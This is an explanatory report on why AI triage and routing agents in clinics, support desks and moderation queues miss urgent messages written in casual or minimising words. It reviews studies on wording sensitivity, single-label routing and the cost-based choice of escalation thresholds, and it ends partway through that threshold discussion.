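# How triage and routing agents should handle urgent messages written in casual words

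## What triage agents do and how urgent messages get buried

A triage agent is software that assigns an incoming message an urgency level, a destination, or both. Clinics use triage agents for messages patients send through online portals, companies for support requests, and online platforms for posts and user reports. The newest agents use large language models, but many already in use in hospitals are older text classifiers trained on messages that nurses labelled by hand. Organizations use these agents because they receive more messages than staff can read promptly. NYU Langone Health's *Digital health tools are reshaping healthcare* reports that American portal messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, based on records from most of the hospitals and clinics that use Epic, the country's largest vendor of electronic health records.

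Some of those messages contain a buried urgency signal, which is content that calls for fast action but that the writer words casually, plays down, or places inside a routine request. The agent should escalate these messages, which means sending them at once to someone able to act on them. If the agent misses the signal, the message waits in the ordinary queue, and the harm depends on what happens before someone replies.

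### From arrival to reply

A patient might send this message to their family doctor at six on a Friday evening: "Hi, could I get a refill of my water tablets? Ran out last week. Been sleeping in the armchair because I can't catch my breath lying down, but it's been hot. Thanks!" When someone who has stopped taking water tablets (diuretics) gets breathless lying flat, it can mean that heart failure is causing fluid to build up in their lungs.

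The patient often does the first sorting. Many portals ask the sender to choose a category, and this sender would probably choose prescriptions. At the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, patients sorted their messages correctly 44% of the time, while software the group introduced in 2023 was right 81% of the time, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*. Health systems tell patients not to use the portal for urgent matters, but some do anyway. The VA, the US health service for veterans, gives its patients this warning, and *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* reports an urgent medical matter in 3 of 70 message threads there.

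Next the agent classifies the text. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) describes software at Kaiser Permanente Northern California that was trained on more than 20,000 nurse-annotated messages. It attaches labels such as "medications", "skin conditions" or "emergent" before a message reaches any doctor's inbox. The water-tablet message should get both "medications" and "emergent". If it gets only "medications", it will be treated as a refill request. Some systems have no urgency label. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes a Stanford pilot of machine-drafted replies that sorted messages into general, results, medications and paperwork.

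The label or score then determines the message's place in a queue. *Utilizing artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (Shah, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built at UCLA that gives every primary-care message a risk score and moves anything above 0.5 to the top of the staff queue. At Duke, people decide the order. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reported in February 2026 that triage nurses in the endocrine clinic see a predicted category before they open a message. A label like "refill" would therefore be the first thing a nurse learns about it. Kaiser's labels route messages to regional teams of assistants, pharmacists and doctors, who resolved 31.9% of them without the patient's own physician.

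A message's place in the queue matters because people tend to read in order. For *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* (2024), Apathy, Hicks and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians and watched them work through their inboxes. Six did not prioritise messages within the ordinary sections, since every message needed handling eventually and sorting only added time. Most clinicians looked first at a section for priority items, but a patient's message reached that section only if a colleague moved it there.

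The reply is the last step. *Characterizing Patient-Clinician Communication in Secure Medical Messages* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) found a median reply delay of 0.6 days at the Mayo Clinic between 2010 and 2017, with 72.2% of replies sent within a day and 90.6% within three. That is reasonable for a refill request, but for the patient in the armchair, a weekend's wait could end in intensive care. The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* describes a patient who mentions weakness and an arm that won't move, and who may not know how little time there is to get to an emergency room. The Federation's software cut the time before clinicians read high-acuity messages from 22 hours to 5. *Developing artificial intelligence to help prioritise patient portal messages* reports that at NYU Langone, the median time to read such messages outside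 business hours fell from 66 minutes to 22. Both are before-and-after comparisons of reading time and don't measure whether patients were spared harm.

A support desk goes through the same stages, but different people handle the messages at the end. In another invented example, a customer writes: "Could you resend the invoice for the space heater? The plug goes a bit brown when it's on, works fine though." The agent files this under billing. Billing requests have a relaxed deadline, so two days later a clerk attaches the invoice and closes the ticket. The wrong destination does more damage here than the slow queue, because the clerk is the only person who reads the message and has no reason to think about plugs. Delay in a case like this can lead to a house fire. In other tickets, it gives an intruder more hours inside a customer's account or lets a fault spread to more customers.

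In a moderation queue, the writer usually hasn't asked for anything. A post arrives because a classifier scored it or because another user reported it and picked a reason from a menu. Suppose someone writes "wouldn't go to the match on friday if i were you lot" under a school's football page, and a reader reports it as spam (this example is also invented). If the agent accepts that reason, the post is queued with thousands of advertisements. A moderator who reaches it on Saturday can delete it, but it is too late to warn the people who were at risk. The pipeline normally produces a decision about content, and removing a post does not by itself tell anyone that a person is in danger.

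### Six ways of burying urgency

The messages in this table are all invented.

| How the urgency gets buried | Invented example | Fact that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Casual wording | "went a bit wonky at lunch, one side of my face all droopy lol, what's good for that" | Possible stroke |
| Minimisation | "Bleeding again this morning, soaked two pads. I'm 30 weeks so I'm sure it's nothing, don't want to waste anyone's time." | Heavy bleeding in pregnancy |
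| Routine request around the danger | "Please move Thursday's appointment. I've had a fever since the chemo and can't face the drive." | Fever during chemotherapy |
| Late mention | Three paragraphs about a late parcel and a refund, then: "PS the battery in the replacement has puffed up and it's hot." | Battery about to catch fire |
| Indirect or coded wording | "Found a home for the dog and gave my records away. Feels peaceful now." | Possible suicide plan |
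| Report about someone else | "Dad hit his head yesterday and he's talking a bit muddled. He won't ring you himself." | Possible bleeding in the skull |

Casual wording and minimisation are easy to confuse. Casual wording is a matter of vocabulary. "Droopy," for example, accurately describes a sign that a neurologist would name differently. Minimisation adds the writer's opinion but no new facts, so removing "I'm sure it's nothing" from a message about bleeding doesn't change how heavy the bleeding is. A message can also combine several kinds, and the water-tablet message has at least two, a routine request and a harmless explanation (the heat).

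Many people also write casually as a matter of course. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Colloquialisms appeared in 59.1% of them, compared with 19.5% of 41 scenarios that physicians had scripted. An agent that does well on tidily worded test cases has therefore had little exposure to the casual wording it will normally receive.

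The Kaiser labels give a rough idea of how often danger appears inside routine requests. Of the 359,144 messages that the software marked emergent over five months in 2023, 148,357, or about 41%, also carried the medications label. This is not a count of buried signals, because the software assigned the labels itself and a message openly asking about a frightening side effect would get both. Still, urgent and routine topics often share a message, and an agent that must choose one topic per message will often discard the wrong one. Apathy and colleagues give the example of the common label "logistics", which covers both a request for an urgent appointment from someone whose illness is flaring up and a note from a patient running ten minutes late.

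Indirect wording is a different problem, because the message may not contain enough information to show whether it is urgent. Rehoming a dog may be a warning sign, or the writer may be moving abroad. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a portal agent with three separate outputs: an urgency level, a set of risk factors, and a judgement on whether the message contains enough information to act on. Reports about someone else are often incomplete too, since the writer knows only what they can see. Such reports arrive regularly, and in the Medicaid sample a parent or guardian wrote for the 8.1% of patients who were under 18. The Stanford pilot excluded messages from people writing for a patient.

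### Wording and content

All six kinds pull apart two things that usually go together, how alarming a message sounds and how dangerous its content is.

| | Dangerous content | Harmless content |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | "Crushing chest pain, can't breathe, PLEASE help" | "URGENT!!! I am DYING to know my cholesterol" |
| Calm wording | "Bit of chest tightness on the stairs since Sunday, left arm's gone heavy. Any chance of a repeat of my inhaler?" | "Could I have a repeat of my inhaler?" |

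An agent that reacts only to tone gets the top left and bottom right cells correct. It raises a false alarm in the top right and misses an emergency in the bottom left, where the wording is calm but the content is dangerous. This report is about the bottom left cell.

People who sort messages respond to style as well. Mitchell Tang and colleagues analysed 3.6 million messages at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system where a nurse or medical assistant usually reads a shared pool and decides what to forward. According to Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026), clinicians personally replied to 38.7% of messages that opened with their surname and 25.7% of those with no greeting. They replied to 49.7% of threads of 200 words or more and 21.0% of those of 25 words or fewer. Content also mattered to who got an answer,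 according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health, Tang's own institution. But writing style accounted for nearly half of the gap between Black and White patients in hearing back from their own clinician, and content for 5.7%. The study counted replies, not missed emergencies, and it cannot prove that style caused the difference. An agent trained on past human routing could easily learn the same pattern.

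### Counting the errors

Under-triage means giving a message a lower urgency than its content warrants, and over-triage means giving it a higher one. Measuring either one requires a reference rating. Basu and colleagues had three physicians place each message on an eight-step scale from self-care to emergency services, and counted any recommendation below the physicians' step as under-triage. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, use a six-level scale but train their models to judge which of two messages is more urgent, then sort the inbox by how many comparisons each message wins. They argue that clinics disagree about what counts as "urgent", and that labels don't put messages with the same label in order. An error in their scheme is an urgent message ranked below a less urgent one.

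For most purposes, it is enough to classify messages as urgent or not urgent. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 50 are urgent. Its agent estimates the probability that each message is urgent and escalates the message if that probability is above a threshold. Setting A uses a low threshold, and setting B uses a higher one.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages caught | 48 | 45 |
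| Urgent messages missed | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms | 995 | 199 |
| Total escalated | 1,043 | 244 |
| Sensitivity | 96% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Precision | 4.6% | 18.4% |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent messages that the agent flags, which is 48 of 50 under setting A. Specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it leaves unflagged, which is 8,955 of 9,950 under A. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly urgent. The person who receives the escalated messages opens about 22 of them for every real emergency under A, compared with between five and six under B. Moving from B to A catches three more urgent messages a day and adds 796 false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

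Precision also depends on how rare urgent messages are. If 800 of the 10,000 were urgent, setting B's sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 80%. Real rates vary with the definition and the inbox. In Basu and colleagues' study, physicians found hazards in 8.2% of messages, after the researchers removed those only about scheduling, billing or refills. The UCLA model had 75% sensitivity, 99% specificity and 52% precision, which imply that only 1 or 2% of the messages in that pilot were high-risk. In the running example, with 50 urgent messages in 10,000, the same model would catch 37 or 38, raise about 100 false alarms and have a precision near 27%. Its reported accuracy of 99% is much less impressive than it looks, because an agent that never escalated anything would be 99.5% accurate in that example.

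Any of these measures can mislead when read alone. In the Medicaid study, a simple word-count classifier reached 97% sensitivity by flagging 1,825 of the 2,000 messages, but its precision was 8.8%, barely better than picking at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to err toward escalation, had a specificity of 99.5% but caught only 3 of 165 hazards. No tool or combination of tools in that study reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity. Settings A and B therefore describe a much better agent than any Basu and colleagues tested, and the trade-off between them is milder than the real one.

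### Five views on what the agent should do

- Escalate whenever in doubt: a missed emergency costs so much more than a false alarm that the threshold should be low.
- Escalate only what responders can handle: people have limited attention and false alarms wear it down, so the threshold should fit the staff available.
- Pass uncertain messages to a person: where the agent cannot tell, it should decline to sort the message and let a human do it.
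- Ask a question before sorting: a short follow-up to the writer can bring out the fact that the first message left vague.
- Put fixed danger-sign rules outside the model: certain facts, such as bleeding in pregnancy, should trigger escalation whatever else the message says and whatever the model's estimate.

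## Why agents miss danger described in casual words

An agent can miss a sign of urgency buried in a message because its language model responds to wording as well as facts, or because the routing system has nowhere to record a second fact. Researchers have shown the first problem in controlled experiments. The second follows from the way many routing systems work, but there is little data on how many emergencies agents miss because of it.

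### Same facts, different wording

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patient messages without changing the clinical facts and checked whether language models changed their advice. They used 61 synthetic cancer cases, each a patient summary with a question, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

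Each message had nine rewritten versions. One swapped the patient's gender and another removed it. Five changed only the typing, by adding exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or by using all lower case or all capitals. An "uncertain" version added hedges to imitate patients with health anxiety, and a "colorful" one made the language more dramatic.

Another model then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. Language models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so Gourabathina and colleagues counted only the change beyond what repeating the question produced. These are some of their results for the advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

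| Rewrite | Advice changed either way | Changed to "manage at home" | Changed to "manage at home" against clinicians' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncertain" | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| "Colorful" | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

A colorful rewrite changed the home-care advice for about 13 more messages per hundred than asking again did. A changed answer isn't always less safe, since it may send someone to a clinic unnecessarily. The third column counts only reductions in care, and the fourth counts only those that contradicted clinicians' answers. Advice about seeing a clinician changed less than home-care advice. Wrongly dropped visits rose by 2.0 points with uncertain wording and 3.6 with colorful wording.

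Lower case is probably the closest of the nine to ordinary casual typing. It changed fewer answers than hedging but seems to have reduced care more, although the margins of error overlap. The reduction for typos was too small to distinguish from zero.

Colorful, dramatic language reduced care more than any other rewrite, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply reacted to alarm. Gourabathina and colleagues don't explain why. They treat their findings as evidence of brittleness and decline to predict which way a given style will push the advice. Overall accuracy stayed about the same after the rewrites even as wrongful reductions in care went up, so a clinic that monitored only accuracy could have missed the problem.

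The study has weak points. The smaller Llama 3 model both wrote the gender and tone rewrites and read the answers, and clinicians' labels covered only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. A model can also change a fact by accident when it rewrites for tone. Neither tone rewrite quite plays symptoms down, but *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test that comes closer, of OpenAI's consumer health service, ChatGPT Health. When family or friends played symptoms down, advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

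### Do newer models still do this?

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, addresses the worry about altered facts. Ten physicians judged original and rewritten cases, and none saw two versions of the same case. The researchers could then keep only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions.

On those cases the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 and 14.2 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. It fell by only 1.3 for MedGemma, Google's medical model, but MedGemma started with the lowest accuracy. These averages include gender rewrites, and hedging alone could lower accuracy more. When GPT-4o judged whether a patient needed a visit, hedged wording cut its accuracy from 96.0% to 86.6%.

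Very small edits sometimes changed what the models recommended. One cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing, and asked if this was a side effect of treatment. The hedged version said "some difficulty" and asked if this was "likely" a side effect. Physicians recommended a visit and a test for both versions. Four of the five models dropped both recommendations after the edit.

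The same kind of edit could also make models recommend more care. For a patient with stomach pain after a spicy lunch, none of the five models recommended a test when given the original wording, but all five recommended an unnecessary one when given the hedged wording. Across the whole benchmark, the models recommended unneeded care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. That weakens the 2025 paper's suggestion that unusual style mainly reduces the care models recommend. Together, the two studies suggest that style adds noise to the advice and that some of the resulting errors affect people who need help.

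Physicians' majority verdict also changed in roughly 9% to 27% of the tone rewrites, depending on the rewrite and the question. Different physicians read the two versions, so some of these changes reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors. Some probably occurred because the rewrite changed the meaning.

The follow-up tested models well behind the current frontier (GPT-4o came out in 2024), so it doesn't show whether tone still affects the strongest ones. A newer paper on a related failure, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and four open models on conversations between an emergency nurse and a patient. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and clinicians wrote another 50. The tested models assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5,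 first after the opening four turns and again as more of the conversation arrived.

The opening turns held the chief complaint, the patient's stated reason for coming, and more conversation after them brought no significant improvement. When Srirag and colleagues deleted stretches of the later turns, the results barely changed, but deleting the complaint made them worse, and they stayed worse. Moving the complaint to the very end brought performance back to normal once the models reached it, which suggests that the complaint's content matters more than its position.

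Claude and GPT-5.5 could still find the important facts. When asked to list red flags from the turns after the complaint, they agreed on an average of 3.8 per simulated conversation in the most urgent group. But as the conversation went on, the four open models gave the correct urgency level a lower and lower probability. The researchers measured this probability only on the open models, so the two findings come from different systems. All six models under-triaged the most urgent cases at every stage.

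Emergency clinicians did far better than the models on a sample of 50 simulated conversations in which both could choose when to commit to a level. On a score where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct levels and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, all three clinicians scored above 0.88, while the best model scored 0.295.

If the same thing happens with written messages, it would explain much of why agents miss buried signals. In the water-tablet message, the writer asks for a refill and mentions the breathlessness later, as background. An agent that settles on "refill" could correctly identify the breathlessness and still give it almost no weight. This extrapolates from emergency interviews to portal messages, though I think the extrapolation is fairly natural.

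The test conditions may also make the models look worse than they would in use. The models ran with extended reasoning off in the main tests, although turning it on made four of the six worse. They also had to answer with a single number, and answer format can greatly affect results. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), the same advice from six models was scored as under-triage 50% of the time when they wrote it in prose and 21% of the time when they chose a letter.

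The evidence on the newest models concerns fixation on the main complaint, while the evidence on tone comes from older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor result in the Medicaid study fits either explanation, because that study didn't vary the wording of its messages.

### Messages a model understands and still sorts differently

Casual writing often has nonstandard spelling, and in India it is often in Roman letters instead of the language's own script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages from pregnant women, mothers and caregivers to an Indian maternal-health organisation. In their sample of 3,153 messages, over 80% of those in Hindi and 73% of those in Telugu were in Roman letters. Human annotators labelled each message as emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information, and the researchers compared the models' labels with the annotators'.

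Roman script lowered a combined accuracy score by 1 to 8 points for the better models, and by up to 24 points for some model-language pairs. Its effect on emergencies was less obvious. The results below show how the models classified true emergencies, averaged over Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3.

| Model's label for a true emergency | English | Native script | Roman script |
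|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |

The models catch about the same share of emergencies whatever the script. When a message is in Roman script, they mainly label the emergencies they miss "insufficient information" instead of "non-emergency", which could even be safer if a person promptly reads everything in that group. More worryingly, the models missed about a third of emergencies in every script, although the prompt told them to prefer "emergency" when in doubt and not to penalise chatty or ungrammatical messages.

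Khullar and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because people write about different problems in Roman script. They had GPT-4o convert the Roman messages back into native script and ran the sorting again. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0. Both were then close to their scores on messages that people had typed in native script, so the script itself accounts for most of the gap.

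To find out where the errors arose, the researchers had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning that a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, wrote before choosing each label. For Roman-script Hindi, the reasoning showed an adequate grasp of the message in 72.6% of the errors. For Kannada, the model hadn't understood the message in 80.6% of the errors. The researchers also compared translations of the same health questions, keeping only the pairs that the model had understood in both scripts. The score was 74.8 in native script and 70.9 in Roman.

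In one example, a user asked in Hindi written in Roman letters what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o correctly described this as a general inquiry with no symptoms, but labelled it "insufficient information". It labelled an equivalent question in English "non-emergency".

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its label, so the split between misreading and mis-sorting is approximate. Still, Srirag and colleagues found much the same gap between finding a fact and acting on it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a case that looks similar, in which a patient with ischaemic heart disease mentions chest tightness while asking whether the problem is really anxiety. The model called the symptoms very consistent with anxiety, noted the heart disease, and listed warning signs that would call for emergency care if they appeared. Clinicians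 judged this a triage mistake because the urgent advice was conditional and came second. An explanation that mentions the danger is therefore weak evidence that the agent has sorted the message correctly.

### One label per message

Even a model that weighs every fact properly can only give an answer that the system allows. Anthropic's *Ticket Routing*, a guide to sorting support requests with Claude, recommends the common practice of using mutually exclusive categories. In its sample prompt, a request "may have ONLY ONE applicable intent", chosen from order tracking, refund or exchange, and a general category for support, feedback and complaints.

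One message in the earlier table is about a late parcel and a refund, with a postscript about a hot, swollen battery. The correct category under these rules is "refund or exchange". Even if the model recognised the fire risk, it would have no label for it. The guide's evaluation wouldn't reveal the problem, because it compares the chosen category with the correct one and doesn't check the model's reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku scored 89% on the guide's 91 test tickets, and labelling the battery message "refund or exchange" would have counted as correct.

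One of the guide's examples shows how an agent can overlook the second issue in a message. A customer complains that pop-up adverts block the whole screen and also asks what address is on file. The model answer gives the single label "support, feedback, complaint", and its one line of reasoning mentions only the account information. An agent could miss a more dangerous problem, such as a scorched plug, in the same way.

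Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses in its guide: customers often express needs indirectly, Claude may prioritize a customer's emotion over the underlying problem, and it may struggle to find the primary concern when a message raises several. Anthropic recommends adding more examples to the prompt and clearer rules about which issue takes priority. Those changes would help the model choose a better single label, but the other issues would still go unrecorded.

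For companies with dozens of categories, the guide suggests a chain of classifiers, where the first picks a broad area such as billing and the next picks a topic within it. This could make buried signs of danger even easier to miss, because once a ticket enters the billing branch, every remaining option is a billing topic.

The guide's code uses Claude 3 models from early 2024, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models. The design problem doesn't depend on the model's age, since a stronger model would follow the one-label rule at least as faithfully. When a message raises two issues, a single topic label necessarily discards the second. The share of discarded issues that are emergencies is unknown and will differ between a clothing shop and a clinic. Kaiser's software avoids this problem by allowing both "medications" and "emergent" on the same message.

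### Summaries and sentiment scores

Some systems shorten a long message or thread before they sort it, and can easily cut a passing remark. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco left out clinically relevant information, mostly from the examination findings and the history of the presenting complaint. Reviewers rated the potential for harm low on average, at 0.57 out of 7.

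An older model wrote those summaries from clinical notes, and no triage agent read them. They make it plausible that summarising hides urgent remarks in patient messages, but don't show that it does. The risk is probably higher when the summary is meant to state what the writer wants, because "wants a refill" would then be a fair summary of the water-tablet message, even though it omits the urgent remark.

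A support desk may also use a sentiment score, which rates how positive or negative a message sounds, to help set priority. This makes sense for spotting customers who are about to leave, but it would miss calmly worded emergencies, because phrases like "works fine though" and "Thanks!" make a message sound more positive. This follows from how the score works, but the tone experiments didn't test it. They tested general advice from language models, not a sentiment score feeding a queue. Their results for colorful wording do give reason not to assume that a language model without a sentiment score simply ranks upset writers first.

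### Who gets missed more often

Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, worries that software will take it as a sign of medical need when patients can describe illness in words the system recognises. Human triage is already uneven. Basu describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments, in which staff under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. They under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than White patients, and Black men 41% more often than White women. The audit covers human decisions, so it can't show whether software makes the mistake Basu worries about.

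UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a more direct test, published by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. Using emergency department records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, they paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later deteriorated. They asked three open-source models which patient should be seen first. When given neutral clinical information, all three did much better than chance at choosing the patient who later deteriorated.

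The researchers then added details to the records, such as age, past drug use or frequent emergency visits, and checked whether the model switched to the wrong patient. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that they made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing someone as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and dataset, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history caused them in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

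Stigmatising phrasing did more harm than neutral phrasing every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 points. Part of that gap could come from differences in the medical facts rather than from stigma, because the paired phrases don't always describe the same situation. One pair compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with active heroin use that day.

The study by Jarrett and colleagues is good evidence that irrelevant or loosely relevant details in a record can lower a sick patient's priority. It concerns what staff wrote about patients, not how patients wrote about themselves, but it is relevant to portal messages where the agent also reads the chart. A patient with a long psychiatric history who writes "feeling a bit off, heart's racing" could then be given too low a priority because of both the vague wording and the chart, though they didn't test that combination.

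The evidence on gender is less settled. In the 2025 rewriting study, Gourabathina and colleagues found that after most rewrites, the models wrongly dropped a recommended visit more often for women than for men. In the 2026 follow-up, most of the accuracy gaps between female and male patients were not statistically significant. The exception was MedGemma, which did consistently worse for women when judging who needed a visit.

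## The case for escalating whenever in doubt

Supporters of this approach argue that an agent should escalate even a message that is probably harmless, because a nurse who opens an unnecessary alert loses a few minutes, while a stroke patient whose message waits until Monday may never speak normally again. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that protocols for stroke, sepsis and heart attacks already deliberately accept false alarms to avoid missing emergencies.

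Escalating whenever in doubt suits casual wording because the agent only has to recognise a small chance of something serious, without working out what "a bit wonky" means. A writer who adds "I'm sure it's nothing" may lower the agent's estimate of that chance, but if the threshold is low enough, the agent will still escalate the message.

### How low the threshold should be

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) sets out the standard rule for decisions where one mistake is worse than the other, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. This can mean acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

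For triage, let p be the probability that a message is urgent. C_miss is the extra harm when an urgent message waits in the ordinary queue instead of going straight to someone who can act. C_false is the extra cost when someone deals with a harmless message immediately. The expected costs are then:

- leaving the message in the queue: p × C_miss
- escalating it: (1 − p) × C_false

Escalating is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss. Adding p × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

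**escalate when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

Only the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm matters. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, but they don't have to put a price on a life. Medicine has had an equivalent rule for treatment decisions since 1980, when Pauker and Kassirer set the threshold at harm / (harm + benefit).

| A miss costs as much as | Escalate above |
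|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% |
| 10 false alarms | 9.1% |
| 50 false alarms | 2.0% |
| 200 false alarms | 0.5% (1/201) |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% |

Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed emergency and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody chose that ratio. The UCLA model described earlier moves messages up the queue when their score is above 0.5. If those scores are accurate probabilities, that threshold gives the two errors equal weight.

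Elkan also notes that the harm from an error can differ from case to case, as it does with card payments of different sizes. A possible stroke could therefore justify a lower threshold for escalation than a possible urinary infection. Missing an urgent message also probably does more harm at six on a Friday evening than on a Tuesday morning, when someone will read it in the ordinary queue within hours.

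A ratio of 200, meaning one miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, strongly favors escalation. In the running example, 50 of 10,000 daily messages are urgent, so the average message has a 0.5% chance of being urgent, just above the escalation threshold of 1/201. An agent that couldn't tell messages apart should therefore escalate all of them. That would produce 9,950 false alarms, while escalating nothing would produce 50 misses, which are as bad as 10,000 false alarms. An agent with some skill should hold back only the messages it has reason to consider less likely than average to be urgent.

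### Settings A and B

Moving from setting B to the more sensitive setting A prevents 3 misses a day but adds 796 false alarms, or about 265 for each miss prevented.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Total daily cost of A | Total daily cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,195 | 699 |
| 200 | 1,395 | 1,199 |
| 265 | 1,525 | 1,524 |
| 500 | 1,995 | 2,699 |

Even at a ratio of 200, B is the better setting. A escalates 799 messages that B leaves in the queue, but only 3 of them (0.38%) are urgent, which is below the 0.5% threshold. Escalating when in doubt therefore doesn't always mean choosing the more sensitive setting. Some of the 799 may still be worth escalating, so a setting between A and B might be better than both.

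If each false alarm takes a nurse three minutes, the 265 false alarms at the break-even point take about 13 hours. Many people would spend that much of a nurse's time to get one more stroke seen promptly, though perhaps not one more rash. But this calculation assumes that the last false alarm of the day is no more of a burden than the first, and people who would limit escalation to what responders can handle dispute that.

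### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated. Of the messages it gives a 0.5% chance of being urgent, about one in 200 should turn out to be urgent.

*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a worked example from osteoarthritis screening, where a miss is considered twice as bad as a false alarm and the threshold for acting is therefore one third. A patient has a true probability of 0.40, so the right choice is to act. An overconfident model triples the log-odds and puts the probability at 0.229. This is below the threshold, so the benefit of using the better threshold disappears.

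The same distortion would do far more damage at the low thresholds this view recommends. With a nominal threshold of 1/201, an agent that tripled the log-odds would escalate only messages with a true probability above about 15%. The clinic would believe the agent was treating a miss as equal to 200 false alarms, when the actual figure was about six.

Smaller errors also matter when the threshold is low. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that a constant bias in an agent's estimates shifts its effective threshold by the same amount. A bias of half a percentage point hardly matters at a threshold of 50%, but at 0.5%, estimates that are half a point too low raise the effective threshold to 1%, which halves the weight the agent gives to a miss.

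A service can avoid some of these problems without correcting the probabilities. Elkan observes that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases in roughly the right order, and recommends finding the best cut-off by testing on real cases. Yamin and colleagues suggest the same for language models. Most of the models they tested were poorly calibrated but good at ranking, so a hospital could choose the cut-off using a modest sample of its own reviewed cases. The sample may need to be larger when emergencies are rare, because if one message in 200 is urgent, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about five urgent messages.

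### Who sets the ratio, and how

Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is correct everywhere. A crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight could reasonably choose different ones. They propose that clinicians at each hospital set a target. If nobody has set one, the system should ask for one, or apply a safety-first default and say so.

Patients should probably help the organisation choose the ratio, because misses harm them. False alarms take up staff time, so a clinic short of nurses has a reason to set the ratio low even if its patients would not agree. Someone could show a group of staff and patients the daily counts for settings A and B and ask which they prefer, without discussing probabilities. Anyone who chooses A is treating one miss as at least as bad as 265 false alarms.

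If nobody specifies how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, the balance depends on the model's default behavior. Yamin and colleagues reused clinical cases from the test of ChatGPT Health mentioned earlier, with 64 emergencies among 576 variants in their main analysis. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies and raised false alarms on about 10% of the other cases. Without a stated ratio, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates between 12% and 28%.

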